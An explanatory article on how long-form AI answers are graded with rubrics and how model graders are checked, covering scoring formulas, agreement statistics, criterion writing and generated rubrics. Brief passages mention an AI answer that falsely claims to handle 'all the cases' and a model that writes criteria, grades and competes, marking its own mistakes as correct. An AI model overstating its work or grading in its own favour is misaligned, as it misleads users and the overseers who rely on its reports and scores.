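# How long AI answers are graded with rubrics, and how the graders are checked

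## What is a rubric, and how does it turn a long answer into a score?

A rubric is a list of separate criteria against which a grader scores a piece of work. Teachers have long marked essays this way. In the past few years, AI developers have adopted the method to score the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They use it mainly for long-form answers, which run from several sentences to many pages and have no single correct wording. Examples include advice to a patient about a painkiller and the report, often thousands of words long, that a "deep research" system writes after searching the web.

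A second language model usually does the marking because people's time is expensive. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, needed about 500 hours of skilled work to get dependable human verdicts on 2,458 criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, paid about $12 for a model to do all the grading in a small training experiment. But using a model means that someone has to check whether it marks well.

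### Reference texts and single marks

Short factual questions don't need a rubric. If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", a program can compare the reply with the stored answer "Canberra". This comparison fails on long answers, because two good explanations may share few words, and a bad one may differ from a good one only by a missing "not".

Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *LFQA-E*, measured how badly it fails. They collected 1,618 questions from examinations and an internet forum, each with a reference answer that experts had reviewed, and 7,323 pairs of competing answers. People then decided which answer in each pair was better, or called a tie. ROUGE, a standard measure that counts the words an answer shares with the reference, gave the same decision 52.6% of the time. Going by length alone gave 47.7%. A separate group of annotators with doctorates reached 79.9%.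 (The pairs were deliberately hard to tell apart, so ROUGE would do better on an easier set.)

Those annotators were already doing something close to grading with a rubric. They used the same reference texts as ROUGE, but they picked out the pieces of information the question called for and looked for each one in the two answers, whatever the wording.

The other shortcut is to have a grader read the whole answer and give it a single score, such as six out of ten. A six could go to a sound but thin answer, or to a thorough one that contains a lethal error. As Peng and colleagues write, "A single holistic score easily hides critical errors". A developer trying to fix the model also can't tell from the six which requirement the answer failed. Rao and Callison-Burch add that a grader who judges several qualities at once tends to mix them up, so that fluent prose raises the score for accuracy.

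Educators call a rubric "holistic" if it gives one overall mark and "analytic" if it scores several qualities separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds a finer type, the "atomic" rubric, in which every criterion is a minimal yes-or-no statement. Most scoring of long-form answers now uses atomic rubrics or something close to them.

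### From criteria to a number

A criterion is one statement that a grader marks as met or not met, such as "The answer warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure". Each criterion has a weight, a number that fixes how much it counts. A negative criterion describes a fault and has a negative weight, so it takes points away when it is met. (This takes some getting used to: for a negative criterion, "met" is bad news.)

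The model grader, also called a judge, verifier or autograder, is the language model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion. It receives the question, the answer and a criterion, and returns a verdict of 1 for met, 0 for not met or, in some schemes, 0.5 for partly met. Rao and Callison-Burch's software sends the grader each criterion in a separate request, to keep one judgment from influencing the next, and requires a short reason with each verdict. Grading one answer against thirty criteria therefore takes thirty requests.

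The usual formula, which Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, apply to research reports with weights from −5 to +5, multiplies each verdict by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the positive weights:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $v_i$ is the verdict on it. Suppose a patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets, and the rubric has four criteria.

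| Criterion (invented) | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | +5 | 1 | 5 |
| Names a safer painkiller, with its dose | +3 | 0.5 (no dose) | 1.5 |
| Advises the patient to check with a pharmacist | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Tells the patient to stop the blood-pressure tablets | −4 | 1 (fault present) | −4 |

The points add up to 2.5 and the positive weights add up to 10, so the score is 0.25. Without the fault, the score would be 6.5 divided by 10, or 0.65. A stricter scheme that counts "partly met" as "not met" would give 0.10 with the fault and 0.50 without it.

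The denominator includes only the positive weights so that a perfect answer scores exactly 1. If the −4 were included, the denominator would shrink to 6 and a perfect answer would score 1.67. An answer that has the fault and meets none of the positive criteria scores −0.4, which Rao and Callison-Burch raise to 0. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, divides by the sum of all the weights, and *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) sets the weights to add up to 1. Neither uses negative weights, so both methods give the same score as the formula above.

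A thin but harmless answer can get the same score as a fairly good one with a dangerous instruction. If the harmless answer half meets the first criterion, misses the next two and contains no fault, it also scores 0.25, and only the separate verdicts tell the two apart. Good marks elsewhere can also outweigh a fault. An answer that meets all three positive criteria but tells the patient to stop the tablets scores 0.6, more than the 0.5 for a safe answer that meets only the first. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that the formula treats criteria as independent of one another and simply adds them. The rubric's writer chose the −4 penalty for that fault, and the formula can't correct it if it is too small.

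Developers average these scores over many questions to benchmark models. They also use the scores as rewards in training, where the model learns to produce whatever scores well.

### How to tell whether two graders agree

Researchers check a model grader by comparing its verdicts with human labels, which are verdicts from one or more people on the same criteria. The most obvious statistic is raw agreement, the share of criteria on which the two verdicts match, but it is also the most likely to mislead. Answers from good models meet most of their criteria, and two graders that mark most criteria as met will often agree by chance.

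Real figures of this kind exist for HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) examined 60,896 verdicts by physicians on whether answers met its criteria. The physicians marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of the verdicts, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. A case typically had two physicians, so two physicians agreed roughly 77.5% of the time.

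That sounds respectable. But imagine two graders who never read the answers and each mark 77% of criteria as met at random. They both say "met" in 0.77 × 0.77 of cases and both say "not met" in 0.23 × 0.23, which adds up to 64.6% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the graders actually cover:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.775 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} \approx 0.36$$

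Here $p_o$ is how often the two graders actually agreed (77.5%), and $p_e$ is how often they would have agreed by luck alone (64.6%). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *AdversaBench* (2026) gives the customary labels of "strong" for a kappa above 0.8 and "moderate" for one from 0.6 to 0.8. The kappa of 0.36 is well below both ranges.

Out of 400 criteria, two graders each mark 308 as met and 92 as not met, and they agree on 310. But of the 92 that one grader marks as not met, the other agrees on only 47, or about half. Their agreement is therefore weak on failures, which are what most people want a grader to find.

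Two other statistics bring this out by treating each type of verdict separately. Both use recall: of all the criteria that the human labels mark as not met, say, the share that the grader also marks as not met. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall for "met" and the recall for "not met". Macro F1 also takes in precision, the share of the grader's "not met" verdicts that the human labels confirm. It combines precision and recall into an F1 score for each type of verdict,

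$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and then averages the F1 scores. The table sets the grader from the example, with the other grader's verdicts as the human labels, beside a useless one that marks everything as met.

| Statistic | Grader in the example | Grader that always marks "met" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 77.5% | 77.0% |
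| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Raw agreement barely separates the two graders, and the other three statistics do so easily.

These measures can rank the same two judges differently. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Meta with 1,000 answers, of which 83 broke a rule. Judge A caught 63 of the 83 and raised 133 false alarms; judge B caught 47 and raised 69. Raw agreement and macro F1 rank B higher, as does kappa when calculated from the same counts (0.42 against 0.38). Balanced accuracy ranks A higher (0.81 against 0.75).

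Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy because they want to compare models. If two models differ by ten percentage points in how often they break the rule, judge A will measure a gap of about six points and judge B a gap of about five. Balanced accuracy, unlike macro F1 and kappa, also stays the same when the mix of good and bad answers in the test set changes. This is a good argument for using it to rank models, but a weaker one for using it to choose a judge that estimates how often a single model breaks the rule. The true rate here is 8.3%, and judge A would estimate 19.6%, while judge B, which has the lower balanced accuracy, would estimate 11.6%.

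Kappa can be low even when graders mostly agree. If nearly all verdicts are the same, the agreement expected by chance is high, which lowers kappa. Two graders who each mark 95% of criteria as met and agree on 92% have a kappa of 0.16. *AdversaBench* credits Feinstein and Cicchetti with discovering this paradox in 1990. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of criteria marked as met. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two models grade the same research reports, raw agreement was 78.5%, about the same as among the HealthBench physicians, but kappa was 0.53 because "met" and "not met" were more evenly mixed. The two teams of human labellers in the study by Peng and colleagues agreed on 90.4% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.81.

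Many published checks of model graders still lead with raw agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models at choosing the better of two answers. On RewardBench, one of their test sets, raw agreement was higher than kappa by 6 to 21 percentage points, and on another, MT-Bench, by 34 to 41. (Part of the MT-Bench gap is an artefact, since the raw figure there leaves out the pairs that people had called ties.)

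### Where the error enters

A rubric score can be wrong because a criterion is flawed, because the grader misjudged whether the answer meets a criterion, or because the criterion or the verdict relies on a false claim. Each problem needs a different fix. Agreement statistics measure only how well the verdicts match human labels.

A criterion can be vague, badly weighted or missing. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a medical answer containing a safe instruction with a copy in which the dose is a hundred times too high. The same grader, using the same rubric, gave the two answers indistinguishable scores. A grader can mark every criterion correctly and still miss such an error if no criterion covers the dose. Other criteria cannot be marked at all. Peng and colleagues discarded about 6% of the criteria they had collected as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including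 some that required the "most up-to-date" information but gave no date or source to check against. Flaws in a rubric tend to last because the makers of several leading benchmarks write the rubric once and then treat it as correct, as *RubricCraft* (2026) points out.

A verdict can be wrong even when the criterion is clear. In a case that Peng and colleagues condensed from a real one, an assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused and explained that its workspace had a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion required the assistant to avoid quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The model grader had all the information needed for the right verdict, but it marked the criterion as met because no secret had been revealed. The human label was "not met" because the refusal itself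 revealed the rule.

A grader can't always tell whether a factual claim is true from the answer alone. Farrow and colleagues gave a grader an explicit criterion about fabricated evidence, and it caught 90.6% of the invented studies they had planted. It also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended. The criterion was sensible and the grader applied it as written, but the grader's knowledge of the medical literature was out of date. The person who writes the criterion can have the same problem. If a rubric requires a maximum dose that the guidelines have since lowered, a careful grader will mark down answers that give the new dose. If the human labeller also remembers the old dose, the grader's verdicts will match the human labels, and comparing the two won't reveal the error.

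## How are criteria written, and what goes wrong in them?

Writing a rubric takes much longer than grading with one. Sharma and colleagues report that ResearchRubrics, their benchmark for deep research systems, took more than 2,800 hours of human work. It has 101 questions, so that is an average of about 28 hours per question. Each question has between 20 and 43 criteria, for a total of 2,593.

### How two teams of experts did it

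Three people worked on each ResearchRubrics task. The first wrote the question, often from an idea found on a user forum, and drafted the criteria. The second sent back comments until both approved a version. The third, who had not been involved before, reviewed the result and made any final changes. No language model drafted any criteria, because Sharma and colleagues worried that people who only check a model's draft would anchor on it.

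"Expert" here means a writer with a strong background in science or engineering and skill in designing tasks. The writers chose subjects they knew, but a question about history did not necessarily go to a historian.

Some criteria restate what the question asks for. Others are implicit and cover what a well-informed reader would expect without having to ask. An explanation of a medical treatment, for example, should mention side effects. Implicit criteria are harder to write, since almost anyone can turn an explicit request into a checklist. They are also hard to meet. When Sharma and colleagues tested three commercial research systems, about half of all failures were failures to meet implicit requirements or to combine information from several sources.

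A criterion with a weight of 4 or 5, the top of the scale, is mandatory, and an answer that misses it is inadequate. Criteria with weights from 1 to 3 are optional. Knowing which kind an answer missed helps in interpreting its score, because an answer at 60% might lack something essential or might only lack polish. Both kinds count toward the score by weight alone, so meeting two optional criteria worth 3 and 2 makes up for missing a mandatory one worth 5.

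In *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), specialists wrote the criteria for 1,100 tasks in law and finance, many based on questions that clients really bring. The 182 writers held law degrees or, for finance, a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. They wrote 19,356 criteria, between 10 and 30 per task, with weights from −10 to +10. To make the weights less arbitrary, a writer first picked one of six labels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that label's range.

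The writers also had to follow rules. Each criterion had to be correct, test exactly one thing and contain all the information needed to mark it. It also had to be objective, meaning that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it. The criteria in a rubric could not overlap, and together they had to cover everything a perfect answer would contain. A second specialist reviewed each rubric, and an automatic check looked for broken rules.

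At the end, specialists who had not written the task marked "agree" or "disagree" beside each criterion and gave a short reason. They agreed 93.9% of the time. This is a good result, and it shows that a second specialist usually found a finished criterion accurate and relevant. It doesn't show that the second specialist would have written the same criterion or noticed a missing one. The average rubric has 17.6 criteria, so if the rate holds across the benchmark, a typical rubric contains about one criterion that another specialist would reject.

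The rules didn't prevent every problem either. One of the published sample tasks asks how a bank can keep enough liquid assets through a market shock. A 10-point criterion requires the answer to state "all 4 of the following steps", and the grader can only mark it as met or not met. An answer with three of the steps therefore gets zero points, the same as an answer with none. This may be reasonable if the plan would fail with any step missing, but if the steps are useful separately, four smaller criteria would be fairer.

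### One bad criterion, rewritten

The patient in the previous section wants to know whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets. The rubric could contain this criterion, with a weight of +6: "Gives clear, up-to-date advice on safer painkillers and their doses, and says when to get professional help."

This criterion is nearly impossible to mark, though it sounds reasonable. It combines several conditions, so two careful graders can disagree about an answer that names a painkiller but no dose. "Clear" is a matter of taste. "Up-to-date" has no date attached, so a verdict that is right today may be wrong next year. The grader has to work out which painkillers are "safer", which is what the patient was asking. The last part overlaps with another criterion in the rubric, which gives 2 points for sending the patient to a pharmacist, so one sentence in the answer would earn credit twice.

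A better version might look like this.

| Rewritten criterion (invented) | Weight |
|---|---|
| Names paracetamol as an alternative to ibuprofen | +3 |
| Gives the adult limit for paracetamol as 4 g in 24 hours (UK patient leaflet, on the date of the question) | +2 |
| Explains any medical term it uses, such as "anti-inflammatory", in everyday words | +1 |
| Recommends another anti-inflammatory painkiller, such as naproxen, as a safe substitute | −4 |

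The positive weights still add up to 6, so the split doesn't give this topic more weight. An answer that leaves out only the dose now gets 4 of the 6 points, whereas a strict grader would have given it none before the split. The part about professional help is gone because the pharmacist criterion covers it.

The new version introduces a weakness, because its first criterion gives no credit to an answer that suggests a different but good way to treat the pain. The more specific a criterion is, the more likely it is to exclude a right answer that its writer didn't think of.

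One compromise is to include a short list of examples in the criterion. Many criteria in ResearchRubrics end with a few acceptable answers in brackets, and the model grader's instructions state that these lists are not complete. To test whether the examples help, Sharma and colleagues had a model remove them and leave everything else unchanged. For met-or-not-met verdicts, macro F1 between the model grader and human experts was 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points higher with the examples than without them, depending on which research system had written the answers. That gain is small, but adding a few words in brackets takes little effort.

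Whether a criterion is worded positively or negatively changes the score. In the previous section's example, telling the patient to stop the tablets had a weight of −4, and the answer scored 2.5 out of 10, or 0.25. If the writer had instead given +4 for "Does not tell the patient to stop the tablets", the same answer would have scored 6.5 out of 14, or 0.46. A blank answer would have scored 0.29, because it would have earned the 4 points for not giving that advice.

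Akyürek and colleagues deal with this by asking writers to describe something that is present in the answer, whether good or bad. When they compare categories of criteria, they also use a second formula, which measures how far an answer lies between the worst and the best possible result:

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i - N}{P - N}$$

Here $P$ is the sum of the positive weights and $N$ the sum of the negative ones. In the example, $P$ is 10 and $N$ is −4, so the score is (2.5 + 4) / (10 + 4), or 0.46, under either wording. The drawback is that the blank page now scores 0.29 under either wording.

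### How often are published criteria defective?

Before building their benchmark, RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues audited 300 criteria from four published benchmarks, including ResearchRubrics, whose criteria people had already written or checked. They needed criteria that people could mark reliably, so they checked whether someone with only the task and the answer could reach a yes-or-no verdict that another person would reproduce. They removed criteria that depended on personal preference or on information the grader wouldn't have, combined several independent conditions, or repeated another criterion.

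The ambiguous and unverifiable ones made up only the 6% or so mentioned in the previous section, which is a fair advertisement for careful human writing. The share might well be higher in rubrics that nobody had reviewed. Some of the faulty criteria were also easy to save: a demand for the "most up-to-date" information can stay if the task names a source or a date. (Some claims remain undecidable even then, and a later section takes them up.)

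An audit of this kind can't catch a false criterion. Intel's data-centre revenue grew in 2024, but the criterion "States that Intel's data-centre revenue fell in 2024" would pass, because it tests one thing, has a date and needs no judgment of taste. Any two graders will agree on whether an answer says it.

That error comes from a real rubric. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) examined the expert rubrics for 45 questions from three finance benchmarks and found errors in three of the rubrics. The Intel rubric listed revenue declines in two divisions whose revenue had grown. A rubric about the restaurant chain Shake Shack subtracted two kinds of cost from a measure of profit that by definition excludes them. The Tesla rubric gave a figure for car sales in the last quarter of 2024 that didn't fit its other figures, and an analyst recognised it as the previous quarter's.

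Three in 45 is best read as a minimum. Lee and colleagues confirmed two of the errors against company filings beforehand, but the Tesla error only came up because an analyst noticed it while comparing rubrics for another purpose. Three experienced analysts read all 45 rubrics. Two of them named all three errors between them, and the third didn't comment on any, and even preferred the faulty Shake Shack rubric to the alternative because of how it distributed the points. Reading a rubric with a view to using it is evidently not the same as checking its facts. (The figure also counts whole rubrics, while the 6% above counts single criteria, so the two can't be compared.)

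### Finding what a rubric leaves out

A missing criterion is harder to catch than a false one because it isn't on the page to be checked, and a rubric with a large gap can look complete. *RubricCraft* proposes finding such gaps by collecting several attempts at the same task and looking at how they differ.

Its running example is a request to add a column of totals to one sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. The rubric requires a column labelled "Total", correct sums and no changes to other sheets. One attempt uses formulas. A second has the same numbers as fixed values, so they will be wrong as soon as anyone edits a sale. A third uses formulas but also restyles a heading on another sheet.

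The first two attempts get the same score, though most people would much prefer the first. The rubric doesn't cover the difference between them, so it needs a new criterion about formulas. The rubric is also ambiguous about the third attempt, because graders can disagree on whether restyling a heading counts as changing the sheet. Comparing the three attempts makes both flaws obvious, though they are hard to see from the rubric alone.

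The full method has four steps:

1. Models from different families attempt the task under varied settings. The aim is variety, since attempts that are all excellent or all hopeless reveal little.
2. A model grader marks every attempt on every criterion and gives its evidence.
3. Another model looks for patterns. If attempts differ in a way that no criterion covers, the rubric has a gap. If good attempts keep failing a criterion, the criterion may be unfair. If the verdict changes when the grader repeats it, the wording is probably ambiguous.
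4. A further model repairs the rubric, and the grader marks the same attempts again, so that any change in the scores comes from the rubric.

*RubricCraft* also flags any criterion that every attempt meets, because it doesn't help tell the attempts apart. But the paper doesn't treat this as proof of a defect. A safety requirement, for example, should stay even if every attempt meets it.

The evidence for the method is weaker than its main result suggests. On 259 spreadsheet tasks, the method's rubrics passed 29.5% of the outputs that were wrong according to the benchmark's answer files, compared with 42.6% for rubrics that a model wrote from the task alone. But the researchers built the method's rubrics from a single attempt per task, so there were no differences between attempts to compare. The first drafts of these rubrics did about as well as the repaired versions. The model that wrote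 them had also been shown how a correct workbook differed from the original. The model that wrote the other rubrics had not, which probably explains much of the gain.

A smaller experiment used attempts from three model families and led to repairs on 20 tasks where the single attempt had revealed no problem. Models reviewed 19 of these repairs and judged that 11 improved the rubric, 4 made no real difference and 4 made it worse. They also judged the benchmark's own answer file to be wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks. Disagreement between a rubric and several independent attempts therefore seems to be a good sign that something needs rechecking, though 19 cases reviewed by models can't establish much more than that.

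The method also misses any important point that every attempt leaves out, because it finds gaps by looking for differences between attempts. Someone who knows the subject might still think of that point.

People disagree about whether to write criteria before or after seeing answers. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had its annotators write from the question alone, so that they couldn't tailor the criteria to favour a particular answer. The opposing view is that people don't fully know what they want until they see some attempts. *RubricCraft* cites an earlier study, EvalGen, which found that people revise their criteria as they grade. Both concerns are reasonable, so a sensible compromise would be to write the first version before seeing any answers, then test it on answers from models that won't be in the final comparison.

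### Can a model write the rubric?

Criteria take 28 hours a question to write, so it is tempting to have a model write them as well. The results so far are mixed.

The strongest evidence against this comes from Zhang and colleagues. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already picked the better one, and deliberately kept difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each question, and a senior reviewer merged them, keeping only what both supported. Most rubrics ended up with four to six criteria. Each of seven models then chose the better answer in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the human-written one. The table gives the results for four of the models.

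| Model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, and some models do worse than that because of how the pairs were chosen. For all seven models, the human rubric beat the model's own by 22 to 28 percentage points. The grader and the pairs were the same each time, so the difference must come from the criteria.

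Gemini-3-Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it generated for a question, up to 32, but reached 75.4% with only two criteria picked at random from the human rubric.

In one case, the model's criteria didn't account for an unrealistic request. A user asked for a program to convert any database query from SQL to another language, "to handle all the cases". The human criteria required the answer to admit that this wasn't realistic and to say which cases it would cover. The model's criteria were based on a literal reading of "all the cases" and required particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned. As a result, the model rejected the honest answer and accepted one that falsely claimed to be complete.

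In a more debatable case, the whole question was "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", with no interest rate. The human-written criteria rewarded an answer that asked for the rate and penalised one that assumed 3% and did the calculation. Plenty of users would prefer the calculation, as long as the assumption was stated, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in taste between the models and these particular annotators.

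A similar caution applies to what Zhang and colleagues call the "hallucination rate", the share of generated criteria that match nothing in the human rubric. It ranged from 54% to 76% across the five rubric-generation methods they tested, but the human rubrics were short by design, so a criterion missing from them may still be good. It is more worrying that the best method recovered only 53.8% of the human criteria, even with the help of general criteria that people had written.

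Sharma and colleagues kept the experts' criteria and asked a model to make them more detailed. The model grader's agreement with human experts, measured by macro F1, fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, which is little better than tossing a coin for each criterion.

The paper concludes that automated expansion cannot replace expert curation, which is more than its test can support. The model was told to write a single sentence of about 100 words that kept everything in the original criterion and added examples, definitions and any missing information. Those instructions nearly guaranteed bad criteria, because a sentence like that is bound to bundle several conditions. The experts also probably marked the answers against the original wording, in which case a grader that correctly applied a stricter version would count as wrong. The test is good evidence against this way of rewriting criteria,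 but only weak evidence on whether a model could write good ones under better instructions.

### Cases where generated rubrics did well

Lee and colleagues gave their models many more resources for writing rubrics. Their questions come from financial research, where the right answer often depends on a figure that changes every quarter. Human experts first write general guidance on matters such as evidence and calculation, and screen a bank of reusable criteria for 200 kinds of task. For each question, a writer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, searches the web and runs calculations to establish every value that a correct answer should contain. It can use only sources from before a stated cutoff date, and it never sees the answers that the rubric will score.

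A model from a different family, Claude Opus 5, then reopens each source and repeats each calculation. Ordinary code checks that the rubric follows the rules, including that no source is dated after the cutoff, and a person steps in if the process fails. The models can spend up to 110 minutes on one question, compared with 28 hours of human work per question in ResearchRubrics, which included writing the question.

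To see how much the full process adds, Lee and colleagues also asked the same writer model for a rubric in a single request. They counted how many of the experts' criteria each rubric contained, in two ways. In the first count, a generated criterion matched an expert's only if it had the same requirement and the same expected value, such as a revenue figure. In the second, the same requirement was enough.

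| Benchmark | Single request: same value | Full system: same value | Single request: same demand | Full system: same demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 32.5% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 77.7% |
| FrontierFinance | 32.9% | 40.7% | 46.7% | 44.6% |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 46.4% | 80.8% | 87.8% | 93.5% |

The model was already fairly good at identifying what to check, but much worse at supplying the right answer. A criterion that leaves out the answer, such as "States the company's revenue for the quarter", passes a wrong figure as easily as a right one unless the grader happens to have the correct figure. Most of the improvement came from the research and checking. Removing the review stages lowered the share of criteria with matching values on BigFinanceBench from 60.8% to 41.9%.

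In a blind comparison, three in-house analysts chose between the expert rubric and the generated one for each of the 45 questions, based on which they would rather grade with. Across 135 comparisons, they preferred the generated rubric 107 times and the expert one 21 times, with 7 ties. The analysts thought many of the expert rubrics gave points for facts nobody had asked about, or gave too little weight to the final answer.

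This result is impressive but has a few weaknesses. The bank of reusable criteria was developed from in-house analysts' questions, so the rubrics may suit one firm's habits. The comparison wasn't fully blind, because the generated rubrics used fractional points and the expert rubrics used whole numbers. The analysts also had substantive complaints about the generated rubrics. For example, one rubric gave half its points for a new chief executive's name and start date, when the question was mostly about how the share price had reacted.

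The analysts also disagreed about what makes a good rubric, so no rubric can satisfy all of them. One wanted the points concentrated on the final answer, and another wanted credit for every step of a calculation, so that one mistake wouldn't forfeit the credit for the other steps.

Generated rubrics are not yet interchangeable with experts' rubrics. On BigFinanceBench, the two kinds ranked pairs of answers in the same order about 80% of the time, excluding ties, but their scores differed by 19 percentage points on average. Some of that difference may come from the errors in the experts' rubrics. Even so, a developer who switched from one kind to the other midway through a project could not directly compare scores from before and after the switch.

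*Rubricon* (2026), another system for generating and refining rubrics, uses the same kind of comparison outside finance. It scores the same answers with generated and expert rubrics on four benchmarks, then checks whether the two sets of scores rank the answers similarly. The benchmarks include HealthBench and one of everyday consumer tasks, such as shopping and home repairs. Its developers read many of the expert rubrics before accepting a dataset as a standard of comparison, and they left out many other datasets. This was a sensible precaution, because agreement with a poor expert rubric would not show that a generated rubric is good.

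A model that writes criteria from the question alone tends to miss unstated requirements and to leave out the values needed to decide whether an answer meets a criterion. Newer models haven't fixed this by themselves, since GPT-5.6 Sol still matched fewer than half of the experts' values when it had only one request. Sources, checking and human guidance help a great deal. But most of the disputed points in the finance questions are figures that someone can look up, so the success there may not carry over to questions like the impossible database program, where the main task is to notice that the request makes no sense.

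### When a false belief becomes the standard

The previous section imagined a rubric that requires a maximum dose which the guidelines have since lowered. A model that learned the old dose from its training data can write such a criterion. If the criterion has a weight of +3 in a rubric worth 10 points, a better-informed answer scores 0.3 lower than one from a model that also learned the old dose.

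Human labels won't expose the problem even if the labeller knows the new dose, because anyone who follows the rubric has to mark that dose as wrong. The score would be wrong even if kappa were 1.

If the writer leaves the number out and asks only for "the correct maximum dose", the grader has to supply the number from its own knowledge, which may also be wrong. A model that both writes the criteria and grades the answers can introduce the same false belief at either step. In BLUEX v2, a benchmark based on Brazilian university entrance exams, one model wrote the criteria, graded the answers and was also one of the competitors. Unless an outside answer key or a person corrects such a model, it marks its own mistakes as correct, and models that give the right answer lose points.

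Having a second model review the rubric helps only if it doesn't share the first model's mistaken belief. In the *RubricCraft* experiment with three model families, some repairs made rubrics worse by accepting a mistake that all three had made. The reviewer in Lee and colleagues' system is more likely to catch such a mistake because it has to open the source and look at the number.

Lee and colleagues warn that their rubrics could favour models from the same families as the models that wrote and reviewed them, even when the figures in them are sourced. A finance question can often be read in more than one way, or answered with more than one accepted method of calculation, and a model may tend to make the same choices as others in its family. On their benchmark of 100 questions, GPT-6 Astra, from the writer's family, came first with 77.3%, and Fable 5.1, from the reviewer's, came second with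 71.6%. Muse Spark 1.3, from neither family, came third with 71.2%. The first two may simply be better at the job, and these scores alone can't show whether the rubrics favoured them.

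## When can a factual claim be checked at all?

Suppose someone asks whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. A model replies that it normally costs money and that the number to dial is 119. The number is right, but the service is free. A grader could catch the mistake using any of the rubric criteria below, but would need different information for each.

| Criterion (invented) | What the grader needs | How a false claim could still pass |
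|---|---|---|
| States that calling an ambulance in Japan is free | The answer | The rubric's author got the fact wrong |
| Contains no false statement about ambulances in Japan | The answer and knowledge of Japan's ambulance service | The grader believes the false claim |
| Cites a page that supports what it says about the cost | The answer and the cited page | The cited page is wrong |

A grader with no knowledge of Japan can mark the criterion that contains the fact, because it only has to check whether the answer states it. The criterion's author has already looked up the cost, and every later verdict depends on it. If that cost is wrong, true answers would lose points, as with the outdated dose in the previous section.

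The experts who wrote the criteria for *LifeSearch* checked factual requirements against authoritative sources. About 40% of its 4,014 criteria name a specific figure, event or document, so the grader has something definite to look for.

Criteria that name specific facts cover only the facts their author thought of. If a criterion requires the answer to say that ambulances are free, an answer that says so meets it even if it gives the police number, 110, for calling one. The criterion "Contains no false statement" covers every false claim, but the grader then has to know or find out whether each claim is true. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which describes a research agent, says that accuracy is hard to validate reliably in long, open-ended answers, and that trying would take much more labour and time.

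Checking a citation is easier because the grader knows where to look. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, uses separate instructions for rubric criteria and citations. If a claim cites several pages, the grader checks them individually and together, since two pages can jointly support a claim that neither supports alone. A false claim can still pass this check if the page is inaccurate or out of date, and a true claim can fail if the answer cites the wrong page.

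### Supported, refuted or neither

Even a grader with access to the web can't settle every claim. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had people try to settle 1,913 claims from AI answers to 85 questions. The ambulance question and the false answer come from the resulting Japanese benchmark, JSFactCheckBench (October 2026). The table gives the benchmark's four labels.

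| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence shows that the claim is correct | Japan has not announced an end to its ¥1.1 million gift-tax exemption in 2024 | 48.6% |
| Refuted | The evidence shows that the claim is incorrect | Calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money | 13.1% |
| Not enough evidence | The claim states a fact, but the evidence doesn't settle it | Ohtani was born at 21:03 on 5 July 1994 | 29.2% |
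| Unevaluable | The claim isn't one that evidence could settle | The government should be more transparent | 9.1% |

The unevaluable claims include value judgments, remarks by the model about itself, and predictions about what would follow if something happened. They also include vague comparisons, such as the claim that Japan spends "a large budget" on scholarships for foreign students. Adding a figure makes that claim checkable. (The 9.1% is probably on the low side, because a claim got this label only if all three annotators chose it.)

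The claim about Ohtani shows why "unsupported" doesn't mean "false". He was born at some particular minute, so the claim is either true or false, but the annotators couldn't tell which from the pages they had. A lack of pages was rarely the reason, since only two of the 1,913 claims came without any. A longer search might have settled some of the claims that these pages didn't.

The error rate a benchmark reports depends heavily on how it counts claims that the evidence did not settle. Among the settled claims, 21% were false. Counting the unsettled ones as false would raise the error rate to 47%, and counting them as true would lower it to 14%.

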